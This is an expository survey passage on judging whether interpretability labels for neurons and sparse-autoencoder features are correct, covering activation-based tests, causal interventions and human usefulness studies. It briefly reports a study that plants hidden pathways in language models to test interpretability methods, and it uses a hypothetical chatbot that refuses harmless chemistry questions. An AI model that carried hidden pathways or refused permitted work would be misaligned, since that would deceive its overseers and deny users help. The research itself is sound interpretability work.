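Sometimes the corpus has no hard negatives. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the corpus, the explainer will probably leave "Hello" out of the label. The label will then get a perfect score, even on passages the explainer never saw, because those come from the same corpus. It will fail on text where "Tom" appears without "Hello" before it, such as a novel with a character called Tom.

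This worry predates automated labelling with GPT-4. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, and later papers on labels cite them for the term.

Researchers can catch this error by testing the label on another corpus or on new text. If they asked a model to write 20 sentences containing "Tom", probably few would start with "Hello Tom", and the feature would not activate on the rest, which would expose the error. Paulo and colleagues found that median scores barely changed between two collections. This is some reassurance about typical labels, but many individual labels could fail without changing the median. No number of corpora can show that a label holds for all text, so a catalogue would be more accurate if it stated which texts researchers used to test each label.

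### Features that miss their own concept

A better label was available in the cases so far, but some features may not have one. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features activate on texts similar to those already known to activate them. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating texts and had it write ten more like them. For a feature that activated on sentences about watermelons, it wrote new sentences about watermelons. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

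The method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't cause a low result. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the new texts became less likely to activate the features. They think this was because some labels were too general, which is further evidence that such labels are common.

Most of the features tested from a dictionary of about a million for the model Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2 percent) on no more than a fifth.

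The failures seem to be genuine rather than the result of poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. Tian and colleagues showed people some texts that activate a feature, along with one more text whose source they did not reveal. People rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it.

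A label can be a fair summary of everything that activates a feature and still be wrong, because the feature doesn't activate on many other inputs of the same kind. Absorption is one known cause. A better test reveals the problem but doesn't fix the label, and a correct label might need a long list of exceptions. It's also possible that some of these features follow a simple rule that neither the people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed.

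The 6 percent figure may not hold for the whole dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded features that were too rare or that stopped activating when they shortened the texts, which removed 79 percent of the features in their million-feature dictionaries. They acknowledge that the remaining features may be simpler than average. They also found that average sensitivity declines as dictionaries grow, so the problem could become more common.

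### Features of random networks

A correct label might also describe something that the model never learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. The researchers labelled features from both and scored the labels with fuzzing. Labels for the trained and random versions had similar scores in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but those for the random versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest (70 million).

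An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but the same token always enters it as the same vector, and random layers can preserve enough of that pattern for an SAE to find it. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract ideas.

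If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "Tuesday", the label "the word 'Tuesday'" is correct as an input claim, and its high score is justified. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, so there was no consistent pattern to describe. Scores on the control were close to chance. The test can therefore be used to detect whether there is a pattern, but not whether training produced it.

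Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a different experiment that people sometimes confuse with this one. They used ordinary trained models and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction throughout training. Labels for these features were 87 percent accurate on a detection test, compared with 90 percent for features of a normal SAE.

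That result is weaker evidence against the labels than it first appears. The input claim is only about when a feature is active. That depends on the encoder, which was still trained in this version. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7. The test also used random inactive passages, on which over-broad labels do well, so it may have understated the difference between the normal and restricted SAEs.

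The two experiments discredit the use of high average scores as evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model learned, but not the use of the score to measure whether a label fits a feature. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. For claims about what a model learned, both papers recommend comparing the scores with those of a random baseline.

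### Which statistics notice a wrong label

Even with good test passages, a tester can summarise the results with a statistic that hides a label's errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets, tested with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. The label "dog" has perfect precision, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. The correct label, "pet", has both perfect recall and perfect precision, so a tester who used only one of these measures would score a wrong label as highly as the correct one.

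Intersection over union (IoU) does separate the three labels. It is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks that any statistic should pass. Both start from a correct label and a list of which inputs fit it. The missing labels test removes about half of the inputs from the list at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random inputs until the list is about twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A statistic passes if its value drops noticeably in both tests for more than 90 percent of neurons. They tried 18 statistics on real neurons from image and language models, and on ideal neurons that matched a concept exactly. Some of the results were:

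| Statistic | Notices labels that are too narrow | Notices labels that are too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | yes | no |
| Precision | no | yes |
| Accuracy | no | no |
| AUC and MAD, as used in CoSy | no | yes |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | mostly | no |
| Correlation on a uniform random sample | yes | yes |
| F1 and IoU | yes | yes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) passed as well.

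Most of the failures happen because components are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.1 percent of inputs, and a label fits all of those inputs and an equal number of others. Its predictions are wrong on only 0.1 percent of inputs, so accuracy falls from 1 to 0.999. If activations and predictions are both either 0 or 1, the correlation over a uniform sample falls from 1 to about 0.71, which is easy to notice. But if the test set combines a few inputs that activate the neuron most with an equal number of random ones, the random half will rarely include any inputs that the label wrongly fits. The correlation then usually stays at 1, as it did for the label "year 2000 and 2001".

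A label that is too broad usually adds related things rather than random ones, as "animal" adds bears to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results.

They describe passing both checks as necessary for a reliable statistic but not sufficient. A statistic that passes can't correct for a corpus in which "Tom" always follows "Hello". It can also be expensive, because a uniform sample has to be very large to include enough activations. Only about ten of 10,000 inputs would activate the neuron above. A tester can save money by more often choosing inputs that are likely to activate the neuron, then giving each of them less weight in the correlation.

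*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used paid raters to compare five labelling methods for image models, at a total cost of 720 dollars. For 100 neurons in each of two models, two raters judged whether each of 90 images per neuron fit the label. The most successful method was the only one designed to explain a neuron's entire range of activation. The others concentrated on the strongest activations, and their labels tended to be too specific to cover the weaker ones. Labels can therefore be too narrow for image models and, for a different reason, too broad for language models. A test that detects only one of these errors would favour the wrong method in one of the two fields.

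### Components with known answers

The best way to check a test is to use it on components whose correct labels are already known, as Kopf and colleagues did with the output neurons of image classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues used similar neurons to compare their statistics. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0. Correlation on a uniform sample scored highest, at 0.88, while recall scored only 0.67 and correlation on top and random inputs only 0.66. This agrees well with the two checks, though the method is different.

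Labelling the output neurons was easier than labelling a hidden neuron, because the correct label was always among the candidates and training had pushed each output neuron towards a category that people had already named. A hidden neuron may have no such category.

Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on artificial activations, each made by combining a few of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, although their reconstructions accounted for 71 percent of the variance. Someone labelling the features of those SAEs could have described each feature's activations accurately and still missed most of the directions used to make the data.

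The FIND benchmark, from 2023, applies the same idea to the descriptions. It contains functions with known rules, some complicated by noise or exceptions, and the explainer has to work out each rule by trying inputs. Researchers can then compare its description with the rule itself instead of relying on a sample of passages. But somebody wrote the rule for every function in the benchmark, so an explainer that does well there could still struggle with a neuron that has no short description.

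## Correctness as predicting the effects of intervention

A label is correct by the second standard if it accurately describes how the model's behaviour changes when someone changes the component. Most of the tests so far measure how well a label predicts the component's activations instead. Even Tigges and colleagues, who ablated neurons, used the resulting damage only to decide how much each error in the predicted activations counted.

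Some labels describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one SAE feature as marking animate plural nouns and as partly causing later verbs to be plural. The first claim can be checked against passages that activate the feature, but testing the second requires altering the feature and seeing whether "the dogs run" becomes "the dogs runs". Such experiments can also reveal things that such passages wouldn't. For another feature in the same paper, lowering the activation made verbs singular more easily than raising it made them plural.

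### Encoded information and used information

The main argument for this standard is that a network encodes more information than it uses. If later layers ignore a neuron, its label can still pass any test of how well it predicts the neuron's activations, but editing the neuron will not change the model's behaviour.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, measured both what information neurons encode and what information the model uses from those same neurons. They studied a multilingual version of BERT, which represents each word with 768 neurons per layer, and compared three ways of ranking those neurons by their relevance to an attribute such as tense or gender. They measured what the top neurons encode by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from those neurons alone. To measure what the model uses,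 they shifted the neurons towards their average values for a different tense or gender and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes".

The ranking that picked the best small sets of neurons for a probe usually did worst in the intervention test. The simplest ranking, which sorts neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, singular and plural words, usually did worse than the other two with probes but better with interventions. For Spanish singulars and plurals in the last layer, shifting the top 80 neurons from the simplest ranking changed 40 percent of predictions as intended, while shifting 140 neurons from the ranking that did best with probes changed only 16 percent.

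Part of that difference comes from the set-up. The simplest ranking sorts neurons by a difference in averages, and the edit moves each neuron by that same difference, so the ranking selects the neurons that the edit moves furthest. Antverg and Belinkov also found that encoded and used information overlap, but the overlap is too loose for a researcher to infer one from the other.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a small study of SAE features for first names, points the same way. It compared how selective ten features were with how much ablating them changed the model's behaviour. The three most selective, for "Sid", "Eve" and "Adam", had the three smallest effects. The correlation across all ten was −0.56, which could be due to chance with so few features. Still, "the name Sid" would be an excellent label by the first standard, yet a reader couldn't tell from it that ablating this feature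 has less effect than ablating the one for "Jane".

### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues built a test of labels on this distinction. They call it an interchange intervention, and they explain it with a neuron labelled "years" and a model that always completes "The year after Y is" correctly:

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but set the neuron to the recorded value. Leave everything else alone.
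3. Read the answer.

If the neuron carries the year and the model relies on it for this task, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't have that role here.

In symbols, call the first prompt the source $s$ and the second the base $b$. Let $z$ be the activation of neuron $a$ on the source, let $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ be the run on the base with that value inserted, and let $\tau$ pick out the model's answer. The label is correct for the task if, for every pair of prompts,

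$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of pairs for which the swap produces the right new answer. Ten years form 90 ordered pairs of different years. If the swap succeeds for 18 of them, IIA is 20 percent.

This test requires the label to predict a particular new answer, so it is much harder to pass by accident than an ablation test. Researchers often learn very little from ablation. Antverg and Belinkov could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in an early layer to zero without changing the output. When they zeroed more, the model mostly produced common words such as "and", and after 600 or 700 it produced meaningless punctuation. For Spanish gender, zeroing 50 neurons caused errors in 1 percent of predictions, and none of those errors was a change of gender. Shifting the same 50 neurons towards the other gender changed the gender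 in 37 percent of predictions.

Huang and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. They grouped labels with similar meanings into a few common concepts, which covered about 80,000 neurons, and wrote two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres for numbers and naming a country's capital for locations. They then ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4 had assigned the relevant label, and swapped the top K percent all at once. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen neurons, and with neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and low on the other tokens.

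On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as random ones. On the numbers task, they did better than random ones but far worse than the neurons chosen by correlation. Swapping a whole layer changed the answers on every task, so the layers did contain the relevant information, especially the first layer. The 20 percent of first-layer neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80 percent of the effect. But Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way.

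These labels were no better than random choice for deciding which neurons to edit. Many were probably false even as input claims, since the highest-scoring labels did badly in the audit of precision and recall. The failure therefore doesn't clearly show that the labels described encoded information that the model doesn't use. The correlation method also relies only on when neurons are active, yet it found neurons with large effects. It had an advantage over GPT-4 because it used activations on the test prompts themselves, but its success still suggests that accurate input claims would have been a fairly good guide to which groups of neurons the model uses.

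### Scoring the effects of steering

Someone has to write a suitable task for each concept in an interchange test, which isn't practical for a million features. Paulo and colleagues therefore proposed an intervention score that needs no task. The model continues some prompts twice, once normally and once while the researcher steers the feature. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how probable the label is as a description of what the text has too much of. The score is

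$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i \sim G_I(x)}[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G(x)}[\log p(z \mid g)]\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $z$ is the label, $i$ is a continuation written under the intervention and $g$ is a normal one. Suppose the label is "Asia", and the scorer gives it a probability of 2 percent after a steered continuation and 0.5 percent after a normal one. The label has become four times as probable, which adds log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Averaging over prompts gives the score.

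In the experiments, each prompt ended at the first token on which the feature was active, and the model generated up to eight more tokens. The explainer wrote its label without access to these continuations, using a list of the next tokens that steering had made more probable on ten other prompts.

The score means little unless the strength of the steering is fixed. If a researcher turns a feature up far enough, the model may write "Asia Asia Asia" after every prompt, and the label will get a high score however little the feature matters at normal levels. Paulo and colleagues measure strength by how far the intervention moves the model's next-token probabilities from their normal values:

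$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. If two tokens normally have a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes this to 0.9 and 0.1, it is

$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

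For each feature, Paulo and colleagues searched for the amount of steering that brought the divergence to within about 10 percent of a chosen value. Every feature therefore changed the output by about the same amount, so a label can score well only if the change it describes is recognisable.

Features of a real SAE had higher intervention scores than features of a random one, and labels scored higher on their own features than when shuffled among features. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were hard to describe by their inputs were, if anything, a little easier to describe by their effects. The two scores were for different labels, one written from activating passages and one from effects, so the correlation doesn't mean that a label that describes a feature's inputs well describes its effects badly.

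Gur-Arieh and colleagues also hold the divergence fixed, but they compare text written while steering the feature with text written while steering a different one. This control is useful because almost any edit changes something. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) compared features thought to influence a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with random active features. At one set of token positions, the selected features shifted the model's preference between answers by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for the random ones. At another position, the random features had the larger effect, 0.237 compared with 0.154. Without the comparison, a researcher might have credited the selected features with an effect in both cases.

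Steering tests can miss components that suppress a concept, a limitation that *FADE* (2025) acknowledges in its own score. Suppose a model mentions volcanoes in one answer out of a thousand, and amplifying a neuron prevents even that. The label "suppresses talk of volcanoes" is correct, but a few dozen continuations will almost certainly contain no mention of volcanoes, with or without steering. To detect the effect, a tester would need prompts on which the model normally talks about volcanoes.

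Estimating effects without intervening would take much less compute, but the estimates aren't yet good enough. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested three attribution methods, which estimate each feature's influence on a prediction, using 116 SAE features and film reviews. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured size of steering effects were below 0.3, and none correlated positively with the direction of the effects. Agreement between such methods is therefore poor evidence that a feature has the effect they attribute to it.

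### Perfect matches that do nothing

In a real model, nobody knows the true features. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, avoided this problem by using a toy model trained to compress 32 known features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. The model drops the ten least important features and represents the other 22 well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one on the eight-dimensional activations. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the closest SAE direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide. Researchers commonly count a feature as recovered if this similarity is high, and Bal set the threshold at 0.9.

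He then presented each true feature by itself 500 times. In the first run of the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched directions were never active, so ablating them changed nothing. In the good SAE, two were never active, although both matched their true features almost perfectly.

The figure of 17 overstates the problem, because only one of them had a similarity above 0.9 and most were such poor matches that no one would have counted them as recovered. Bal then retrained both SAEs with a stricter procedure that made the results reproducible. In the poor SAE, 18 directions passed the threshold and three of those were inert, while in the good SAE all 22 passed and two were inert. These five inert directions are the main finding, because their similarities ranged from 0.986 to 0.9998.

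They arose because the toy model had stored some pairs of features on a single axis, pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one direction for each such axis. Bal's matching ignored the sign, as is usual, so both features in a pair matched the same direction. But an SAE feature can't have a negative activation. For example, one direction was active every time true feature 1 appeared and never when true feature 8 did.

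The same direction could still be used to steer feature 8. When Bal forced the direction's activation to be negative, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the average change in the other features. Ablation therefore suggested that the direction was unrelated to feature 8, while steering showed that it was related. A researcher who monitored the model by watching this direction would miss feature 8 completely, but could still use the direction to steer it. An output claim therefore has to specify which kind of intervention it covers.

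The audit is a good argument against identifying features by geometry alone, but a weaker one for preferring intervention to prediction, because the inert directions also fail the first standard. Checking whether the direction was active when feature 8 was present would have caught the error without any ablation, and Bal recommends that check as a low-compute first screen. He also tried the audit with 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven passed a looser threshold of 0.5, and one of those was inert. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

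### When other components compensate

If two neurons can each produce the right answer, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so someone using this test would reject correct labels for both. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has this problem because it uses theories that define causes by what would have happened without them. These theories oddly imply that if two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, neither broke it, because removing just one makes no difference.

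Language models do behave somewhat like this. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), another layer had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. The paper left open whether the component responsible for an answer is the layer that normally produces it or the one that compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same pattern on ordinary training text for single attention heads, which are the parts of an attention layer, and described it as imperfect and noisy.

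In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether simple factual statements were true, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 53 percent of the model's preference for the right verdict, and in each of the other three models, two neurons accounted for 54 to 57 percent. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron that mattered, and these results qualify that finding.

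Instead of just removing the main neuron's signal, they varied it by a dose $\lambda$. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict, and found that the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3. At the normal dose the unit contributes −2, so it works against the right verdict. If a researcher removes the signal, the dose falls to 0 and the contribution rises to 1. This happens because the unit no longer has a signal to counteract, though it can look like a backup switching on. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of those were such counterweights.

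If that is how compensation generally works, researchers can measure it and allow for it. A label then needs to specify whether it describes what the component contributes by itself or what is left after other components compensate. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and read the answer from one token. Their result also doesn't help with the two stones, where each cause is sufficient. Researchers can ablate two neurons together, but one layer of GPT-2 XL contains about 20 million pairs. An ablation that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence against a component's label, while a specific effect that the label predicted is strong evidence for it.

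### Activations the model never produces

Interventions can also make a wrong label look right. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. The model may never have been in such a state during training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

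Ablation can have this problem too. Suppose the main neuron in the true-or-false experiment has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The halfway point is 4, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2. The researcher meant to remove the signal but instead pushed the activation well below its value for the false statement.

Swapping in values from real inputs is safer, but Grant and colleagues prove that it can still produce combinations of activations that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1). This point is about 1.41 from the centre, so it never occurs naturally, although each of its values does.

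Grant and colleagues call this harmless if the later layers respond as they would have anyway, and pernicious if it triggers a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. To see how often researchers would be fooled, Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers. Liu and Chen then used a method that searches for the direction to swap that best produces a desired answer, such as "she" instead of "he". When the planted pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes on this task went mainly through them.

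The problem seems rarer in ordinary models. Among successful interventions on unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent relied on neurons outside their normal range. About 30 percent did in Qwen2.5-7B on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to be the real ones from the search. Their test limits each later neuron to its usual range and measures how much of the answer remains. It works much less well when every neuron stays in range and only the combination is unusual, as in the example with the circle, so these figures could be too low.

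One remedy is to keep the edited activations close to natural ones. If natural activations lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve, so *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curve. However, Liu and Chen found that closeness to natural activations at the edited layer was a poor guide to whether an intervention had worked through a planted pathway, and was worse than guessing on the pronoun task.

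*Parasite Features* (2026) warns that a spurious link between two directions, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' misleading edit, can pass a causal test even though the model has no such feature. It also cites a 2025 proof that researchers can find any feature in any model if their method of mapping concepts onto activations is flexible enough. This problem affects labels less than other claims about models, because the researcher tests a neuron or SAE feature fixed in advance instead of searching for a direction that passes.

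How much it matters that an intervention puts the model in an unusual state depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues write that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation takes further evidence. "Turning this feature up makes the model write about war" is true if that happens, however unusual the state. "The model uses this feature when it writes about war" needs evidence from an intervention within the normal range, and preferably a check on what happens in later layers.

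### Many neurons and many tasks

A concept can also be spread across so many neurons that every single-neuron label fails. Suppose 100 neurons contribute equally to representing the year. Swapping one of them leaves 99 that still indicate 2023, so the model answers 2024. The label "years" therefore gets an IIA of zero for each neuron, even though the model stores the year in exactly these 100 neurons.

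The verdict is right if the label means that the neuron determines the year by itself, but too harsh if it means only that the neuron helps determine it. IIA counts only complete changes of answer, so testing the weaker claim requires a finer measure, such as how much the swap raises the probability of "2001". The description of the plural feature as "partially responsible" for verb agreement is another such weaker claim.

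Researchers can also label a group of neurons as a whole. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) breaks a layer's activations down into combinations of neurons and describes each combination. It then steers with the whole combination at seven fixed levels of KL divergence and scores the resulting text on how well it matches the description and whether it remains fluent. Labeling the group seems right for concepts like the year, but it isn't needed for every concept, since a single neuron in Llama-3-8B accounted for about half of the model's judgment that statements were true.

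The result also depends on the task. Huang and colleagues note that of two neurons labeled "numerical values", one might detect a number and the other might compare two numbers. A swap that changes the answer to "which is larger" might have no effect on a unit conversion. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering varies with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended, and proposes measuring how consistent a feature's effects are across contexts.

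Huang and colleagues reply that success on even one task is strong evidence for a label, while each failure reduces confidence in it. This is reasonable if the researcher chose the task in advance. Someone who tries 50 tasks and reports the one that worked has much weaker evidence, because a neuron with many small effects will probably pass one of them by luck. The intervention should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender, 49 percent of the predictions became wrong, but only 37 percent of all predictions were the right word in the wrong gender. The other 12 percent were errors that the label "gender" doesn't predict.

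The label "years" leaves testers to choose the task, so two careful testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same neuron. A label that names the task avoids much of this difficulty. For example, one set of swaps can support or refute the label "carries the year when the model works out the next one".

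## Correctness as usefulness to people

People write labels for other people to use. Suppose a chatbot keeps refusing harmless questions about chemistry, and an engineer searching a catalogue of its features for the cause finds a feature labelled "requests for dangerous instructions". She might find the label convincing because it fits the passages listed beside it and confirms what she already suspected. She might use it to predict how the model will treat a question she hasn't tried yet. Or the label might help her fix the chatbot sooner.

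All of these could count as usefulness, but none guarantees the others. A convincing label could lead her to spend a week on the wrong feature. A label that lets her predict exactly when the feature is active won't help her fix the refusals if they come from another part of the model.

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what happens in the model. Plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness when a language model writes the labels, because it writes fluently even when it has found no pattern. Two of the rejected labels for the Llama neuron that responds to fragments such as "stab" sounded sensible but predicted almost nothing.

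An explanation has high simulatability if people who have it can predict what the model will do. These predictions are more direct evidence of correctness than success at a task, because a wrong prediction often reveals a mistake in the explanation. Success at a task also depends on the person's skill, the time available and what else they know.

### The pragmatist argument

Some people would go further and hold that success in use is what correctness amounts to, rather than a sign of it. The philosopher William James defended a view like this about truth in general in the early twentieth century. Applied to labels, the argument runs roughly as follows:

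1. Neurons don't come with names. People add labels for their own purposes, such as predicting a model or repairing it.
2. Nobody can hold a label up against a neuron's real meaning. We can only check whether things turn out as expected when people rely on the label.
3. If two labels would serve people equally well in every situation, there is nothing left that could make one right and the other wrong.
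4. So a label is correct if people who rely on it succeed, and incorrect if they don't.

This view has some merit, since only the engineer's purposes explain why she wants a short phrase instead of a printout of the neuron's weights. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) make the related argument that user behaviour, rather than the designer's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable. That seems right for "interpretable", which describes what people can do with a model, but it doesn't follow that user behaviour should also define what counts as correct.

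The step from the second premise to the conclusion is weak, because the premise is about how we find out whether a label is correct and the conclusion is about what makes it correct. We usually find out whether someone has a fever by reading a thermometer, but a wrong reading doesn't change whether they have one.

False labels can also help people. Suppose the neuron labelled "French text" really responds to accents, and an archivist uses it to separate French letters from English ones. The sorting goes well even though the label is false. Or suppose a researcher searches a million labels for "deception" and gets 50 results, 45 of them wrong. She can test all 50 by steering and keep the five that work. The catalogue has saved her a lot of work, even though most of the labels she relied on were false.

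A pragmatist can answer that a correct label must succeed in the long run, across every use anyone might make of it. Sooner or later the archivist will be given letters in Spanish, and the label "French text" will mislead her. This is a good answer, but it gives up most of what was distinctive about the view. "Every use" includes predicting the neuron's activity on any text and the effect of any change to the neuron. A label that succeeds at all of that is correct by the first two standards, whether or not anyone ever uses it.

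People's purposes still matter in a smaller way. They determine which errors in a label are acceptable and how much detail it needs, much as context, in van Fraassen's account, determines which question an explanation has to answer. The archivist can accept a label that is wrong about Spanish text if she will never see any.

### Can people predict the model?

Most of the evidence on usefulness concerns explanations of a model's whole decisions, such as why it classed a film review as positive. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out the framework that later studies use. They complained that researchers often inferred that a system must be interpretable because it had been useful in some application, or just declared a type of model interpretable. They thought both habits relied on "you'll know it when you see it".

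They proposed three levels of testing. At the most demanding level, users do their real work with and without the explanation, as when doctors make diagnoses. A less demanding test gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of features in an explanation. This is reasonable only if earlier human studies have shown that the stand-in corresponds to what people can use.

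Two of their simplified tasks became standard. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and works out what change to the input would alter the output. Later researchers mostly use an easier version, in which the person predicts what the model will do with an input that someone else has already changed.

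Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 trained undergraduates, who gave 2,166 responses. The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks, one that classed film reviews as positive or negative and one that guessed whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In the forward test, each student went through four steps:

1. Study 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
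2. Predict the model's output on new inputs.
3. Study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. Predict the output on the inputs from step 2 a second time.

Any improvement between the two rounds of prediction should then come from the explanations, though a little could come from practice. Hase and Bansal also made sure the model was wrong on half of the test inputs. Their review classifier was right about 81 percent of the time, so on an ordinary sample a student could have scored about 81 percent by judging the reviews herself and ignoring the model. That strategy scores 50 percent on the balanced sample.

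The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME lists the words or facts that most affect the model's output near a given input, with a weight for each. Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output. A third method shows a similar known example, called a prototype. A fourth shows edits that would flip the decision, and the fifth combines the other four.

Few of the explanation methods helped measurably. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from a starting average of about 71 percent, but by only 1 point on film reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points but did not raise it on forward tests. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, grouping the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test. Only these two were significant at the 5 percent level, and about one would be expected by chance. So even the positive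 results are uncertain, and with margins of error around 10 points, the study could easily have missed real benefits.

An explanation can be true and still not help people predict a model's output. In one example, the model classified a film review sentence containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave that single word as the explanation. Students then had to predict whether the output would change when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited one. Of the 13 students, who were given various explanations, 7 answered correctly.

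### Convincing explanations that don't help

Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated on both datasets, but they raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Students' ratings of individual explanations didn't reliably predict whether they went on to answer correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This interval is too wide to show that ratings are worthless, though people often cite it as proof that they are. At its upper end, students would be roughly 20 points more accurate with explanations they rated 6 than with those they rated 2, which would make the ratings well worth collecting.

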